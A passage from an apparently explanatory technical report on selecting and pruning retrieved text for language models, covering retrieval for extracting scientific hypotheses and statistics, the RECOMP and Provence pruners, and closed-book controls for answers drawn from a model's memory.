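| 5 paragraphs from the trained retriever, after reranking | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| The marked paragraph | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Every selection improved the average score for hypotheses. Authors often restate a hypothesis in different words, so five paragraphs are likely to include one version. The full article includes all the versions, but it also has many paragraphs on the same topic that state no hypothesis, and these can mislead the model.

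A particular statistical result is more likely to appear in a single paragraph, usually in the results section. If the retriever misses that paragraph, the model cannot recover the numbers from elsewhere. Koneru and colleagues checked this by comparing retrieval methods article by article, and found that the gains were mostly in articles where the new method found the marked paragraph and the old one missed it. The query for the second task also includes the hypothesis the model extracted in the first, so an early mistake can lead the retriever to the wrong result.

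The average score fell from 0.24 to 0.20 when the models were given five paragraphs instead of the full article, but the effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.18 to 0.26, while Gemini fell from 0.35 to 0.16. Without Gemini, the average is about the same for five paragraphs as for the full article. Gemini was by far the best of the four at finding statistics in a full article, and no automatic selection matched its full-text score. As the human results on MultiRC suggested, a model that uses the whole text well can lose more when a retriever removes part of it.

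The four models scored only 0.47 to 0.55 on statistical results even when given the marked paragraph, which removes the problem of selection. A perfect retriever would therefore still leave many errors. In one example, the model extracted a result about how often participants mentioned people's "complex mental states", but the annotators had marked the result about "basic mental states". The two results have the same form and come from the same experiment, so choosing the right one takes careful reading.

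The gap between 0.29 and 0.52 somewhat overstates the possible benefit of better retrieval, because the marked-paragraph condition also supplied the correct hypothesis. The model may not have caused all the remaining errors. Koneru and colleagues removed tables before the experiment, and they suggest that the tables may have contained some of the missing details. They also scored the statistics with the help of GPT-4, which can make mistakes.

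### Pruning retrieved text

Many question-answering systems retrieve documents and pass them to a language model, here called the reader. Long documents make this slow and expensive, so a smaller model can prune them first. If the pruner only deletes text, the remaining text is a rationale in the sense used in this report.

In *RECOMP*, Xu, Shi and Choi (2023) trained a pruner to choose whole sentences. For each training question, they added one candidate sentence at a time to the reader's input and checked whether it led to the correct answer. The pruner then learned to score helpful sentences high and unhelpful ones low. The reader stayed fixed, which rules out the crudest codes that a pruner and reader can develop when trained together.

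On three question-answering datasets, the best RECOMP model kept 5% to 10% of the retrieved tokens, with a relative drop in performance of less than 10% (less than four points for a system that scored 40). Xu and colleagues also built a model that writes a summary instead of selecting sentences. Its summaries are not rationales, because they can contain words that are not in the documents.

The pruner in *Provence* (Chirkova, Formal and colleagues, 2025) can keep any number of sentences from a retrieved passage, from none to all. It processes the question and passage together and estimates whether each token is needed to answer the question. It keeps a sentence if more than half of its tokens score above a threshold. To create training data, Chirkova and colleagues prompted Llama 3 to answer questions from passages and cite the sentences it used.

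Provence, a small model that prunes text before a larger reader model uses it to answer questions, was tested on seven datasets, which included questions about medicine, news and university courses. It removed 50% to 80% of the text with little or no drop in performance, and on PopQA the answers improved. Removing about half the text made the reader between 1.2 and 2 times as fast. Pruning saves computation because the reader is much larger than the pruner. In FRESH, by contrast, the support model adds computation because it has to read the full text before a predictor of similar size can classify the rationale.

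Both systems also use titles to help with sentences that depend on their context. Xu and colleagues put the Wikipedia page title in front of every sentence, and Chirkova and colleagues always keep the passage's title. A title would have supplied the missing album name in the FEVER example, where the album appeared only as "it" in the marked sentence. It would not always be enough for scientific abstracts, where the missing detail may be the patient group or the dose.

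### Answers from the model's memory

FRESH's guarantee still holds when a large language model receives only a snippet of the document, but the model can also use facts it learned in training. For example, it can correctly answer who wrote *Hamlet* even when the snippet is about the weather. In that case, the snippet doesn't show what the answer was based on.

BERT was also pretrained on large amounts of text, so this limit isn't entirely new. It matters more for larger models and for questions about facts. It can affect even the classification of film reviews, because a model that recognises the title of a famously bad film could guess that the review is negative even if the snippet contains no opinion. The training data may also include the document itself. Court judgments and scientific articles are often public, so words that the extractor removed could still influence the answer if the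 model memorised them.

A closed-book control tests for this by giving the model the question without any text. Let C be the closed-book score, P the score with the snippet and F the score with the full text. If the full text helps, the share of its benefit that the snippet preserves is

share preserved = (P − C) / (F − C)

Suppose a model scores 60 with the full text, 58 with the snippet and 50 with neither (the closed-book score). Using the snippet loses only two points of accuracy, but that is a fifth of the ten points that the full text contributed. If the closed-book score were 58, the same loss would mean that the snippet contributed nothing.

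Xu and colleagues ran such a control for language modelling, in which a model predicts how a passage continues. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the actual continuation a higher probability. In every condition, the model also received the beginning of the passage, so the first row shows how well it could predict the continuation from this beginning and its training. The pruner learned from GPT-2 and then chose sentences for all three models.

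| Additional text | Length in tokens | GPT-2 (117 million parameters) | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | GPT-J (6 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 37.84 | 19.89 | 11.44 |
| A random sentence | 27 | 36.98 | 19.55 | 11.32 |
| The sentence chosen by RECOMP | 31 or fewer | 33.67 | 18.19 | 10.73 |
| The top retrieved document | 141 | 32.90 | 17.86 | 10.57 |

For GPT-J, perplexity was only 1.5% higher with the chosen sentence than with the whole document. But it was only 8% higher with no additional text, so the difference was likely to be small whichever sentence was chosen. Compared with no additional text, the chosen sentence kept 82% to 84% of the document's benefit for all three models, while a random sentence kept 14% to 17%. These figures are much better evidence of good selection than the 1.5% difference.

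With five retrieved documents instead of one, GPT-2's perplexity was 35.53, worse than with the single sentence. Xu and colleagues also searched these documents for the sentence that made the actual continuation most likely. Using that sentence lowered perplexity to 30.36. A real pruner can't count on reaching that figure, because the search used the text that the model was supposed to predict.

A reader model's prior knowledge can also hide the damage from bad pruning. Chirkova and colleagues chose Llama 2, an older and weaker model, as their main reader because it relies more on the supplied text. A stronger reader might answer correctly even after the pruner had deleted the evidence. RECOMP's summarising model can even return an empty summary when the retrieved documents don't help. This may be the best choice for accuracy, but it leaves the user with no text to check.

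The SciFact control would need repeating for the same reason. A RoBERTa model that received only the claim did little better than always answering "supports", but a current large model may have memorised many of the published findings. This is probably less of a problem for extracting statistics from an article, because the model has to return particular numbers, which it is less likely to have memorised.

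The experiments with large readers also differ from FRESH in that Koneru and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Chirkova and colleagues did not train their readers on selected text. The measured losses therefore include any difficulty the reader has with isolated sentences, and the gains may partly reflect its difficulty with long documents. A large-model version of FRESH would train one copy of a model on rationales and another on full texts, then test both against a closed-book control.
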